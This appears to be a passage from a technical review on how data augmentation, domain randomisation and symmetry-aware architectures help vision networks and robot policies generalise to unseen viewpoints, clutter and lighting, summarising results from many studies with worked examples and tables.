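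Noise also gives no information far from the training examples, because the penalty involves the gradient only at those examples. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Noise moves it a total distance of about 388σ, but typically only about σ in any one direction chosen in advance, such as the direction towards the same table seen from a crouch. Noise can therefore lower L in the Lipschitz bound near the examples, but it does not change d. For the robot that crouched 70 cm below its lowest training height, even a perfectly flat network (L = 0) would only lower the error bound from 211 to 71 cm, because the true distance changes with the camera height even if the network's answer does not.

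### Averaging over a group of transformations

Shifts and rotations work differently from noise, as Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, explain. Such transformations often form a group, which means that any two of them combine into a third and each can be undone. The four rotations by multiples of 90° are an example. The set of all versions gx of an image x is its orbit. Suppose that every version is as likely to occur as the original, and let h be any function of the image, such as the network's loss on it. If h̄(x) is the average of h over the orbit of x, then

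Var h(X) = Var h̄(X) + E[Var_g h(gX)]

The second term on the right is the variation within orbits. Augmentation averages the loss over each orbit, which removes this term without changing the mean. For example, if the loss is 0.1 on one photograph and 0.5 on its mirror image, and 0.3 and 0.7 on a second pair, the four losses have a variance of 0.05. The averages of the two pairs are 0.3 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.01, so averaging removes four fifths of the variance. It therefore estimates the mean loss as precisely as five times as many independent photographs would without augmentation. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same decomposition to explain why augmented training generalises better.

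Some groups are too large to average over completely. For instance, ten objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Data Augmentation* (2026) examines whether a much smaller subset can do as well as the whole group, and uses Fourier analysis to explain why partial augmentation often succeeds in practice.

The assumption that all versions of an image are equally likely rarely holds exactly. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and kitchen photographs are seldom upside down. Chen and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, averaging reduces variance but introduces bias, so augmentation can make a system worse. They also distinguish their account from training with noise, which smooths the function but always changes the distribution of images.

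### Removing and mixing features

Engineers have long used harsher edits than either of these. Chen and colleagues trace the idea back to at least a 1992 program that generated degraded images. Later methods grey out a square of the image (CutOut), fill a patch with random pixels, or blend two images and their labels (mixup). Researchers reported that these methods lowered error on new images and improved robustness to corruption. CutMix, which builds on these methods, replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another.

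Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, offer a theory of why such edits help. They analyse a three-layer convolutional network and assume that every class has two features, either of which is enough to recognise it, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. Most images show both features clearly, but a few show only one. They prove that, without augmentation, the network learns one feature of each class well and the other hardly at all. It then classifies most images correctly but fails on those that lack the feature it learned. Cropping, CutOut and random colour changes sometimes remove a feature, so the network has to learn both.

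A mug's features might be its handle and its opening. A network that has learned both can still recognise the mug when a cereal box hides its handle, so removing features during training prepares the network for some kinds of occlusion. In the theory, mixing instead weakens the original features and adds foreign ones, so the network learns features that withstand more noise. CutMix combines both effects.

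The theory assumes that each of the two features belongs to the class. In real photographs, the background often predicts the label as well, and a network that can no longer rely on the whole object may use the background instead. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found signs of this. They used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. When every training image had a matching background, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 33.4 per cent. Adding mixup, CutMix and random colour changes together reduced it to 15.9 per cent. On one set of generated dog images, the same additions reduced it from 89.1 to 31.6 per cent. They suspect that heavy augmentation strengthened the reliance on backgrounds, though they did not test this directly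 or try the three methods separately.

### Swapping backgrounds and pasting objects

A more direct remedy is to cut out the object and put it on another background. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) describes several versions, which paste in a different photograph, generate a new scene, add noise to the background or repaint it in the style of a painting. Each has drawbacks, for example that a generated scene may contain unwanted objects.

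Roder and Schweighofer automated the process. They divided 287 of the Waterbirds images, about 5 per cent of the training set, into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marked which patches contained a bird. A small network learned from these to find the birds in the other images. A second network filled the holes that removing the birds left in the backgrounds, and the program then pasted each bird onto a randomly chosen background. With no mismatched examples in the original training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.4 to 92.2 per cent. The best competing method, which used exact outlines of every bird, reached 79.1 per cent.

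As in the experiments on digits and colours, the original training data lack certain combinations, and swapping fills them in. This is possible only because the marked patches show which part of the image determines the answer, which the labels do not. Marking some background as bird did little harm, but missing the edges of the bird reduced accuracy substantially, probably because parts of birds then remained in the backgrounds. The way the holes were filled made little difference, and using the average colour of the image lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

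To train for clutter, a program can instead keep the photograph and paste distractors into it, which produces new arrangements without anyone having to move real objects. The program should vary the arrangements, since the networks that Volokitin and colleagues trained with flankers at one distance did not perform well with flankers at another. A pasted object has no matching shadow, and its edges may provide a cue that is absent from real clutter. For a robot, the label also includes a movement. If the program pastes a cereal box between the gripper and the mug, the recorded movement passes straight through the box. Pasted distractors can therefore teach a robot which object to pick up, but not how to reach around the others.

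### Rendering views that no camera recorded

Shifting or tilting a flat image imitates part of the change in framing when a camera moves, but no edit to the image can show the unseen side of an object. For example, if a robot photographs a mug from above and then lowers its camera, surfaces come into view that are missing from the first photograph.

Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026), in *InfiNoVA*, use additional cameras to create training images from new viewpoints. They recorded 70 demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks with five synchronised cameras. For every moment of a demonstration, software built a model of the scene from three-dimensional Gaussians, which are soft coloured blobs with a position, shape and opacity. It then rendered the scene from new positions around the table. The arm and objects are in the same places whatever the viewpoint, so the recorded movement remains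 the correct label. Each recorded demonstration yielded up to 100 virtual demonstrations.

Without augmentation, a policy trained from one camera position succeeded in 65.3 per cent of trials from that position and 7.5 per cent from random ones. Training on the rendered views raised success from random positions to 40.5 per cent, recovering about 57 per cent of the loss. The researchers also tried VISTA, which generates new views from a single image and must fill in whatever that image does not show. Its pictures looked realistic, but in one sequence a cube vanished, and later a second cube appeared while the robot was holding the first, so the movement in the label no longer matched the scene shown. With VISTA, success from random positions was 7.5 per cent, the same as without augmentation.

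On one task, Gottam and colleagues compared rendering with training on all five real cameras. From random positions, the policy trained on one camera succeeded in 6 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for five cameras and 40 per cent for rendered views. The training sets differed greatly in size and all policies trained for the same number of passes through their data, so the policy trained on rendered views probably also received far more updates. However, the failure of VISTA suggests that additional images alone are not enough. The new cameras all stayed within the half-circle that the real ones covered, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for views from behind the robot.

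Other researchers are making such reconstructions easier to produce and edit. *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* (2026) presents GenSplat, which works from a few uncalibrated images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExoGS*, reconstruct the arm, objects and surroundings separately, so that they can also change the colours, background and objects. When they replaced the object in the reconstructions with others, their policy picked up those objects in 76 per cent of real trials. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations without those objects never succeeded. Changing the viewpoint and colours helped most on a task of putting an object in a box and closing the lid. Changing the objects' positions added little, because the original demonstrations already varied them widely.

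### Overlay and shift on two robot policies

The two-dimensional edits remain attractive because they need only the images a robot already has. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) tested two of them on the vision-language-action models π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Both models had learned from demonstrations and then practised ten simulated tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from rewards. This kind of training often uses an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. After training, the robot needs only the actor.

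Random overlay blends each camera image o with an unrelated photograph m, as (1 − α)o + αm, with α = 0.5 by default. Random shift extends the edges of the image by 10 pixels and then crops it to its original size, which moves the view by up to 10 pixels in each direction. The robot always acted on clean images. Only the learning updates used altered images, and in the main experiments only the critic received them, alongside clean copies.

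After the policies had completed 300 rounds of practice, the researchers tested them on the five visual axes of LIBERO-Plus, 1,662 tasks in total. The table gives success rates in per cent. The average includes lighting and background texture, which don't have their own columns.

| Policy and alteration | Camera | Sensor noise | Layout | Average of five axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 45.7 | 40.7 | 92.2 | 73.9 |
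| π0.5, overlay | 55.1 | 67.8 | 93.0 | 81.7 |
| π0.5, shift | 57.7 | 54.4 | 92.2 | 78.9 |
| π0.5, both | 48.4 | 49.3 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, none | 39.4 | 50.4 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, overlay | 34.0 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, shift | 58.8 | 58.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, both | 42.3 | 55.8 | 67.5 | 69.0 |

Overlay changes the image's appearance, and its largest gain was 27.1 points, for π0.5 on sensor noise. Shift changes the framing, and its largest gain was 19.4 points, for GR00T N1.5 on camera viewpoint. Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that each alteration helps most on the axis it resembles, and advise choosing the one that matches a policy's weakest axis. The match is looser than they suggest, since shift helped π0.5 slightly more with sensor noise (13.7 points) than with camera viewpoint (12.0), and the two alterations helped GR00T N1.5 about equally with noise.

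For both policies, combining overlay and shift was worse than using the better of the two alone. The researchers attribute this to too much disturbance, but quite strong overlays did not reduce performance on their own. π0.5 averaged between 76.6 and 81.7 per cent with α anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 73.9 per cent without augmentation.

When the actor received altered images, the policies' average success fell from 56.7 and 27.0 per cent before any practice to between 0 and 4.3 per cent, whether or not the critic also received altered images. Grooten and Vanschoren think the actor produced too many bad actions on these images. Their learning algorithm, PPO, compares an action's probability under the updated actor with its probability when the robot took it, and limits the update if the two differ too much. The robot had chosen its actions from clean images, so altering the images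 could make the probabilities differ before the actor had learned anything.

An actor can learn from altered images without this collapse, at least under a different algorithm and with an explicit requirement to be consistent. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained much smaller networks with another algorithm and penalised the actor for choosing differently on clean and altered images. Their method outperformed earlier ones by an average of 14 to 69 per cent on the hard settings of three benchmarks.

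It is less clear why altering only the critic's images helps. The researchers kept the vision-language part of each model fixed, so the critic could not improve the features the actor uses. They argue that a critic less sensitive to disturbances gives the actor better feedback. This could explain better learning overall, and π0.5's success on the training tasks rose from 93.2 to 98.0 per cent. But it does not readily explain a gain concentrated on noisy images, which the actor never saw in training. Each result comes from a single training run. Two evaluations of the same policy differed by at most 1.8 points, but a second training run could differ by more. For π0.5 with overlay, the advantage on camera and noise appeared only in the last quarter of training, and at round 200 the policy without augmentation was ahead by as much as 12 points.

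### Narrow transfer and interference

*A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, 2025) offers a cleaner test of how far augmentation transfers, because it varied one factor at a time in simulated demonstrations of six tasks. The table gives the average success rate (%), with a column for each factor varied in training and a row for each factor varied in the test.

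| Varied in the test | Nothing varied in training | Camera | Lighting | Table texture | Table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 25 | 77 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Lighting | 56 | 28 | 76 | 45 | 63 |
| Table texture | 12 | 8 | 16 | 75 | 18 |
| Table height | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | 73 |

Varying the same factor in training and test raised success by 20 to 63 points. In the twelve pairs where the factors differed, success rose five times, by at most 7 points, and fell seven times. Training on varied camera positions lowered success most, from 56 to 28 per cent under new lighting and from 50 to 17 per cent at new table heights. Wang concludes that the factors reinforce one another, but these figures mostly show either no transfer or interference. One possible reason is that a policy trained on a hundred camera positions learns less about each.

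Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, looked for interference in the learning process itself. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45°, then trained it further on the same digits at another angle. Accuracy on the first angle fell from 98.7 to 92.1 per cent when the second differed by 30°, and to 25.2 per cent when it differed by 90°. The more the angles differed, the more often training on the two sets of images would change the same parameter in opposite directions. Ordinary augmentation mixes all the angles throughout training, so the network would forget much less than in this deliberately extreme test.

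Mixed random augmentation can still raise accuracy under one shift while lowering it under another. Cho and Chunara also trained networks on photographs and tested them on pictures in other styles. Random augmentation raised accuracy on sketches from 42.0 to 57.5 per cent but lowered it on paintings from 54.4 to 49.1. They then repeatedly took the parameters that had changed most and averaged them with their earlier values, so that later updates would not erase earlier learning. This brought accuracy to 70.2 per cent on sketches and 57.0 on paintings. Averaging parameters can improve a network for other reasons, so the gain does not prove that forgetting caused the drop on paintings.

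## What does domain randomisation do for each?

Data augmentation has to start from recorded images, whereas a simulator generates each image from a description of the scene. In domain randomisation, a program chooses the properties in that description at random from wide ranges, and a network trains on the resulting images.

### From random scenes to real photographs

To train the kitchen robot this way, an engineer first collects three-dimensional models of mugs, tables and other household objects. The engineer then sets a range for each scene parameter to vary, such as the camera's position and angle, the lights, the texture of every surface, the mug's position, and the number and shape of the distractors. A program draws a value from each range, arranges the scene and renders an image. It also records the label, which is exact because the program placed the mug. After many thousands of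 repetitions, the engineer trains the network on the images and tests it on real photographs.

Let ξ stand for the full list of parameters and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the program draws them. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the aim as choosing the network f that minimises

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{x∼p(x|ξ)} [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ]

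which is the expected loss over random scenes and the images they produce. In terms of x = g(s, n), ξ contains both the target s and the nuisance factors n, and the rendering software stands in for the physical process g.

Domain randomisation changes the scene before the image is rendered, whereas data augmentation changes the finished image. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, call the first a rendering intervention and the second a post-rendering intervention. For example, if the rendering program lowers the virtual camera, a cereal box may cover a mug's handle and the shadows change shape in the image, but the label remains correct.

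Like augmentation, domain randomisation can widen coverage by varying the camera and lights, and can make distractors and textures uninformative by varying them. If the program chooses the tablecloth independently of the mug, then P(mug | tablecloth) = P(mug), so a network gains nothing by relying on the tablecloth. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes this argument for irrelevant factors in general. The network must still learn to separate the mug from the bowls, and the random scenes only give it practice at this. The method also does not recover a handle hidden behind a box.

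The two uses rest on different assumptions. For coverage, Jin and colleagues assume that the randomised simulator could have produced every real image. Invariance may need a weaker assumption, as Mozifian and colleagues argue that textures need not be realistic, provided they vary in training wherever they vary in reality. By this argument, a network that has learned to ignore thousands of artificial tablecloths must also ignore a real one unlike any of them. Their supporting theorem assumes that the robot's reward is linearly related to the scene variables, with Gaussian noise, so it gives no guarantee for a network that works from pixels.

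Some evidence suggests that this invariance extends to unfamiliar surfaces. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, a 2025 paper on humanoid door opening, reports success rates of 5 to 20 per cent on such surfaces after training without visual variation. Training with random solid colours and varied lighting raised them to between 65.8 and 70 per cent, although real doors and walls are rarely a single flat colour. Using a tenth of the available realistic materials lowered success rates by only 4 to 8 per cent compared with using them all.

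### Distractors in the training scenes

*Applying Domain Randomization to Synthetic Data for Object Category Detection* (Borrego, Dehban and colleagues, 2018) traces domain randomisation to Jakobi, who observed in 1997 that robot controllers evolved in a simulator exploit its unrealistic details. Jakobi countered this by randomly varying whatever in the simulation had no basis in reality.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomisation to train networks to locate an object precisely enough for a robot to grasp it. The object was a geometric shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. In the simulated training images, they gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, added up to ten distractor objects, and moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box centred on a rough estimate of the real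 camera's position. The average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

They then left out parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average error on real photographs in centimetres.

| Training scenes | Target alone | With distractors | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
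| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of the training scenes quadrupled the error on test scenes that contained them, but hardly changed the error when the target appeared alone. Most of the harm from clutter was therefore excess risk. The ablation does not show how much of that harm arose because the distractors were unfamiliar. In another test, a network learned to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, and a robot using the network then picked the can out of a group of other groceries in 9 of 10 trials. The network had evidently learned to ignore more than the distractors it was trained with, though ten trials is a small sample.

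The camera results say little about unfamiliar views, because the real camera never moved. Randomising its position mainly spared the researchers an exact calibration.

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) extended the method to detecting cars in street photographs. Their program scattered textured cars and "flying distractors", such as cones and spheres, in front of random photographs. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. The full method scored 73.7. Keeping the lights fixed lowered the score to 67.6 and removing the random car textures lowered it to 69.0, while removing the distractors lowered it by only 1.1 per cent. Distractors may have mattered less because the background photographs contained plenty of irrelevant objects, and because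 the test left out small cars and cars cut off by the edge of the image.

### When randomisation erases a useful cue

In these scenes a car could float at any angle in front of any photograph, so a road in the image did not make a car more likely. This hardly matters for a nearby car, but a distant one may cover only a few pixels. Suppose the odds that a patch of the image contains a car are 1 to 10, the patch's pixels double those odds, and its position on a road multiplies them by ten. If the two cues are independent, the combined odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. A detector that has learned to ignore the road gets odds of only 1 to 5, or 17 per cent.

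Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, kept the road informative. Their program first draws a type of road r, then global properties g such as the curve of the road and the position of the sun, then lanes and pavements cᵢ, and finally objects oⱼ that belong on them. The probability of a scene is

p(r) · p(g | r) · ∏ᵢ p(cᵢ | g) · ∏ⱼ p(oⱼ | cᵢ)

where the last factor puts cars in lanes and houses beside the road. Unstructured randomisation draws the objects without regard to c.

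With 25,000 images each, structured scenes gave an AP of 77.3 on large, clearly visible cars, against 56.7 for unstructured ones. When the test also included small and heavily hidden cars, the scores fell to 52.2 and 24.0. More images did not close the gap. On a similar test, 100,000 unstructured images scored 25.6, while 1,000 structured ones scored 43.7. Placement does not explain all of the difference, because the structured scenes also had more realistic materials.

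Structure can itself create a coverage gap. The program puts pedestrians and cyclists on pavements, which doesn't harm a car detector. But a pedestrian detector trained on the same scenes would have no examples of people crossing a road, as the woman in Tempe was doing.

### Choosing the ranges

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) tested a network that estimated the cube's orientation from three camera images, with and without randomisation. Without randomisation, the network's error was 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° on real images, where a random guess would be wrong by 126.5° on average. With randomisation, the error was 6.52° in simulation and 7.81° on real images.

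The same project introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the network improves. For vision, every range starts with zero width. The algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its range, draws the others at random and measures the network's performance. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it moves it inwards.

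The randomisation ranges were about four times as wide on average for a late version of the cube-tracking network as for an early one. The orientation error in simulation rose from 5.02° to 15.76° because the simulated task had become harder, but on real images it fell from 8.93° to 7.48°. The late version had also trained for more than three times as long, so the wider ranges may not explain all of the improvement. Hand-picked ranges gave an error of 7.81° on real images after about the same training time as the late version, so for vision the main benefit of setting the ranges automatically was not having to choose them by hand.

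Overly wide ranges spread the training examples thinly. Suppose ten parameters each vary over twice the range that occurs in real kitchens. Only one training scene in 1,024 (2¹⁰) then falls inside all ten real ranges. Inside those ranges, the ratio q/p is 1,024, so a low average training error gives little assurance about real scenes. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the program almost never draws values near that value.

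Borrego and colleagues found a drawback of this kind. They trained one detector on 30,000 simulated images from a fixed camera and another on 30,000 from a widely moving one, then trained both further on 175 real photographs. On real test photographs, which varied little in viewpoint, the fixed-camera detector had a mean AP of 0.832, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the moving-camera detector 0.748. Both had scored 0.580 before the training on real photographs. However, the light also moved in the moving-camera images, and the test had only 49 photographs. They expected the moving-camera detector to do better on varied viewpoints, but did not test this.

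Wide ranges can also hinder learning by trial and error. In OpenAI's experiments on turning a block, policies took longer to learn when the fixed ranges were wider. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can prevent training from converging, so it widens them gradually.

Engineers can limit these drawbacks by fixing whatever they can measure and randomising the rest. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a study of industrial parts, detection improved when the simulated lens matched the real one while materials and lighting varied. According to He and Xu's survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), choosing the randomisation ranges is still largely a matter of trial and error, though some methods fit them to real measurements.

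### Cameras beyond the training range

*Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when conditions fall outside the training ranges. The system, VINE, steers a robot using cameras mounted in the room. A network maps the obstacles from an image, the camera's approximate position and orientation, and the size of the room. A separate controller uses the map to plan the robot's movements.

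The researchers trained the network on 80,000 simulated views of rooms 6 m wide. In each view, a single camera pointed roughly at the centre of the room from a random position up to 2 m to either side. They scored the maps by overlap, which is the area marked as occupied in both the estimated and the true map, divided by the area marked in at least one. On 10,000 views of new layouts, the overlap was 0.909. If the two maps mark equally large areas, about 95 per cent of each area coincides with the other.

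They then switched off four randomisations that the training program applied as it ran: changes of zoom, errors in the reported camera pose, pixel noise and colour changes. The overlap fell to 0.570, equivalent to about 73 per cent of each map. It had peaked at 0.626 within the first four passes through the data, then declined while the overlap on training views rose to 0.898, which shows that the network was overfitting.

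This drop does not measure the value of randomising the camera's position, because the position, the aim and the room layouts still varied. Three of the four randomisations altered stored images, and the fourth altered the numbers supplied with them. None re-rendered the scene, so they resemble data augmentation more than the rest of the procedure does. The validation views included zoom changes, pose errors and pixel noise, which were absent from the reduced network's training. The researchers removed all four randomisations together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

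With the fully trained network, they increased one disturbance at a time beyond its training range.

| Disturbance | Training range | Test value | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in reported camera pose | about 7.5 cm per axis and 5° | 4 times as large | 0.873 |
| Camera's aim | within 10 cm of the centre on each axis | 3 times as large | above 0.90 |
| Zoom | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Zoom | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
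| Camera position | up to 2.0 m off centre | 2.5 m | 0.88 |
| Camera position | up to 2.0 m off centre | 3.0 m | 0.48 |

Overlap declined slowly for the first two disturbances and for small changes of zoom. An error in the reported pose may have had so little effect because it leaves the image intact. Moving the camera from 2.5 to 3.0 m off centre reduced overlap by 0.40, even though the network had handled the first half-metre outside its range. The circle-drawing models tested by Sethi and colleagues showed a similarly abrupt drop.

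However, missing evidence may have contributed to the loss. A camera 3.0 m from the centre of a 6 m wide room is level with the wall, so the wall or the edge of the image might cut off part of the view. Training another network with cameras up to 3.0 m off centre would show how much of the loss more coverage could recover.

With a standard path planner and one camera, the robot reached its goal in 94.4 per cent of runs. With a perfect map it did so in 99.9 per cent, so errors in the estimated map caused most of the failures. A two-camera version trained on realistically furnished rooms achieved an overlap of 0.840 and a success rate of 90.8 per cent in new rooms with familiar furniture. With unfamiliar furniture, these figures fell to 0.807 and 77.2 per cent. All these experiments were simulated, and obstacles hidden behind others remain an unsolved problem for the system.

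### What the simulator leaves out

Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on a real robot to compare the effects of randomising different factors. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five two-armed tasks, with no real demonstrations. The table shows their real-world success rates, averaged over the five tasks.

| Randomised in training | Success (per cent) |
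|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Distractors | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.9 |
| Background | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 20.8 |
| Table height | 26.6 |
| All five | 37.8 |

Randomising table height helped most, yet Tobin and colleagues had kept it fixed to simplify their task. If Jin and colleagues had also kept it fixed, no amount of variation in the other factors would have provided examples at new heights.

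Distractors appeared in only some of the real trials, and a robot that misjudges the height of the table fails with or without them, so their small gain need not contradict the 2017 ablation. The ranking therefore reflects this robot's main weaknesses. In *VLK* (2026), which concerns a walking humanoid, the order was reversed, and varying the lighting helped more than varying the camera. Success in simulated tests was 41 per cent with no randomisation, 48 per cent with varied cameras, 87 per cent with varied lighting and 90 per cent with both.

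How often the program draws new values also matters. Drawing a new background for every frame instead of once per demonstration raised the average success rate in Jin and colleagues' trials from 15.4 to 21.0 per cent. They suggest this keeps the policy from fitting to a static scene. A simpler reason may be that, with 100 demonstrations per task, drawing once per demonstration gives only 100 backgrounds. Tobin and colleagues found that accuracy suffered with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures.

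Some software cannot vary a factor even when its makers know it matters. Like *InfiNoVA*, *GS-Playground* (2026) builds scenes from three-dimensional Gaussians, which retain the lighting of the original photographs. It can change the brightness and contrast of the rendered image, but this does not move the shadows.

### Adding real data

Real examples can supply some of what a simulator lacks. When Tremblay and colleagues trained their car detector further on 6,000 real photographs, its AP reached 98.5, about 2 points higher than with real photographs alone. Another option is to train on both kinds of data at once. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the loss as

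L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

where α is the probability of drawing a simulated example. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), adding simulated data raised average success on six real-robot tasks from 45.3 to 83.2 per cent.

Mixing real and simulated demonstrations can do worse than using simulation alone. *Zero-HLM* (2026) combined 100 real demonstrations per task with 400 or 800 simulated ones, and a humanoid robot completed 28 and 32 of 60 trials. On the only task where the study tested simulation alone, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations. The paper suggests that the remaining visual difference between real and simulated data limited the benefit of mixing them, though each task had only 20 trials.

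Yet making simulated and real images indistinguishable may not be the right goal. *Physical AI* describes a study in which simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. The best policies could tell simulated inputs from real ones, and a modest visual difference between them helped. One possible reason is that objects also move differently in a simulator, and a policy that has learned to ignore every visual difference cannot tell when to adjust its movements.

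## Which architectures help with unfamiliar inputs?

Augmentation and simulation give a network more examples, while its architecture, meaning how its layers compute and connect, narrows the choice among the many functions that fit the same training images. It makes some functions impossible to represent and others hard to learn. This builds in an assumption about how unseen inputs relate to seen ones, and the quality of the network's answers outside its training coverage depends on how well that assumption holds.

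Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A network trained only on images of mugs on the left of a table therefore computes the same features, shifted, for a mug on the right.

### Symmetry

A function f is equivariant to a group of transformations if, for every transformation g in the group and every input x,

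f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

Here gx is the transformed input and ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. In a convolutional layer, for example, shifting the image by 10 pixels shifts the feature map by 10 pixels. If ρ(g) changes nothing, f is invariant.

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) extended this property from shifts to all combinations of shifts and quarter turns. The first layer applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart, using the same weights. In *Group-Equivariant Poincaré Convolutional Networks* (2026), a recent variant, the layer learns only the weights of the single base filter. Later layers process the maps from all four orientations together. The network can then average over the orientations to get an answer that does not depend on them, as *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

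Suppose a camera looks straight down at a mug, and a filter has one weight for each side where the handle may be: 0.9 for the right, 0.1 for the top, 0.3 for the left and 0.2 for the bottom. Each copy of the filter is rotated 90° anticlockwise from the one before. The handle has brightness 1 and everything else has brightness 0, so each copy's response equals its weight on the handle's side.

| Handle points | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Largest |
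|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Turning the mug shifts the same four numbers by one place. If training on mugs with the handle on the right raises the weight of 0.9 to 1, the largest response rises to 1 for all four orientations, including the three that were not in the training data. The largest response is enough to detect a mug, but a robot that has to grasp the handle also needs a record of which copy produced it.

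*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) concludes that ordinary networks have no built-in way to apply a symmetry learned from some classes to others. It studies networks trained on some classes in every rotation and others in only a few. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, but networks of normal width behaved as it predicts on rotated handwritten digits.

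Microscope slides have no natural top, so *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses networks with built-in rotational symmetry to analyse them. *EquiVLA* (2026) makes a vision-language-action model approximately equivariant to rotations in a plane, from the camera images to the arm's movements, so that the robot needs fewer demonstrations with objects at new angles.

The guarantee covers only the transformations that the designer chose. Turning a mug on a table rotates it in the image when the camera is directly above, but from the side the same turn can reveal a hidden handle, which no rotation of the pixels can reproduce. The same is true of lowering the camera, so a network built for rotations in the image has no guarantee for either change.

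A network can also enforce a symmetry that turns real images into ones that never occur, such as a kitchen lying on its side. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this extrinsic equivariance and argues that it can still make the boundary between classes easier to learn. *Symmetric Models for Visual Force Policy Learning* (2023) counts oblique camera angles and occlusions among such cases, and notes that the constraint has nevertheless improved reinforcement learning. But the constraint can also limit accuracy, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives an example of four points where, under two of the sixteen possible labellings, a constrained model gets at most three right.

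There is little evidence on how well these architectures handle clutter. *Almost Equivariance via Lie Algebra Convolutions* (2023) lists occlusion among the things that break a symmetry but does not test its method on occluded inputs.

### Separate networks for separate factors

An older proposal uses separate networks to identify an object's category and its orientation, on the assumption that these are separate questions. Madan and colleagues tested it in a 2020 preprint, published as a journal article in 2022. They arranged images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They held out one cell from every row and column for testing, so that each category and each viewpoint still occurred in training. They trained networks on a growing share of the other cells while keeping the total number of images fixed.

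One of their datasets, Biased-Cars, has 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes. It shows five car models from directions that span 90° and are divided into five bins, giving 25 combinations of model and direction. Another dataset has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. A third shows handwritten digits at nine positions, and a fourth shows them in nine sizes.

As training covered more combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones rose substantially, even though there were fewer images of each combination. Accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat because each category had become more varied. The researchers also checked that the gain was not just due to the unseen views being closer in angle to the training views.

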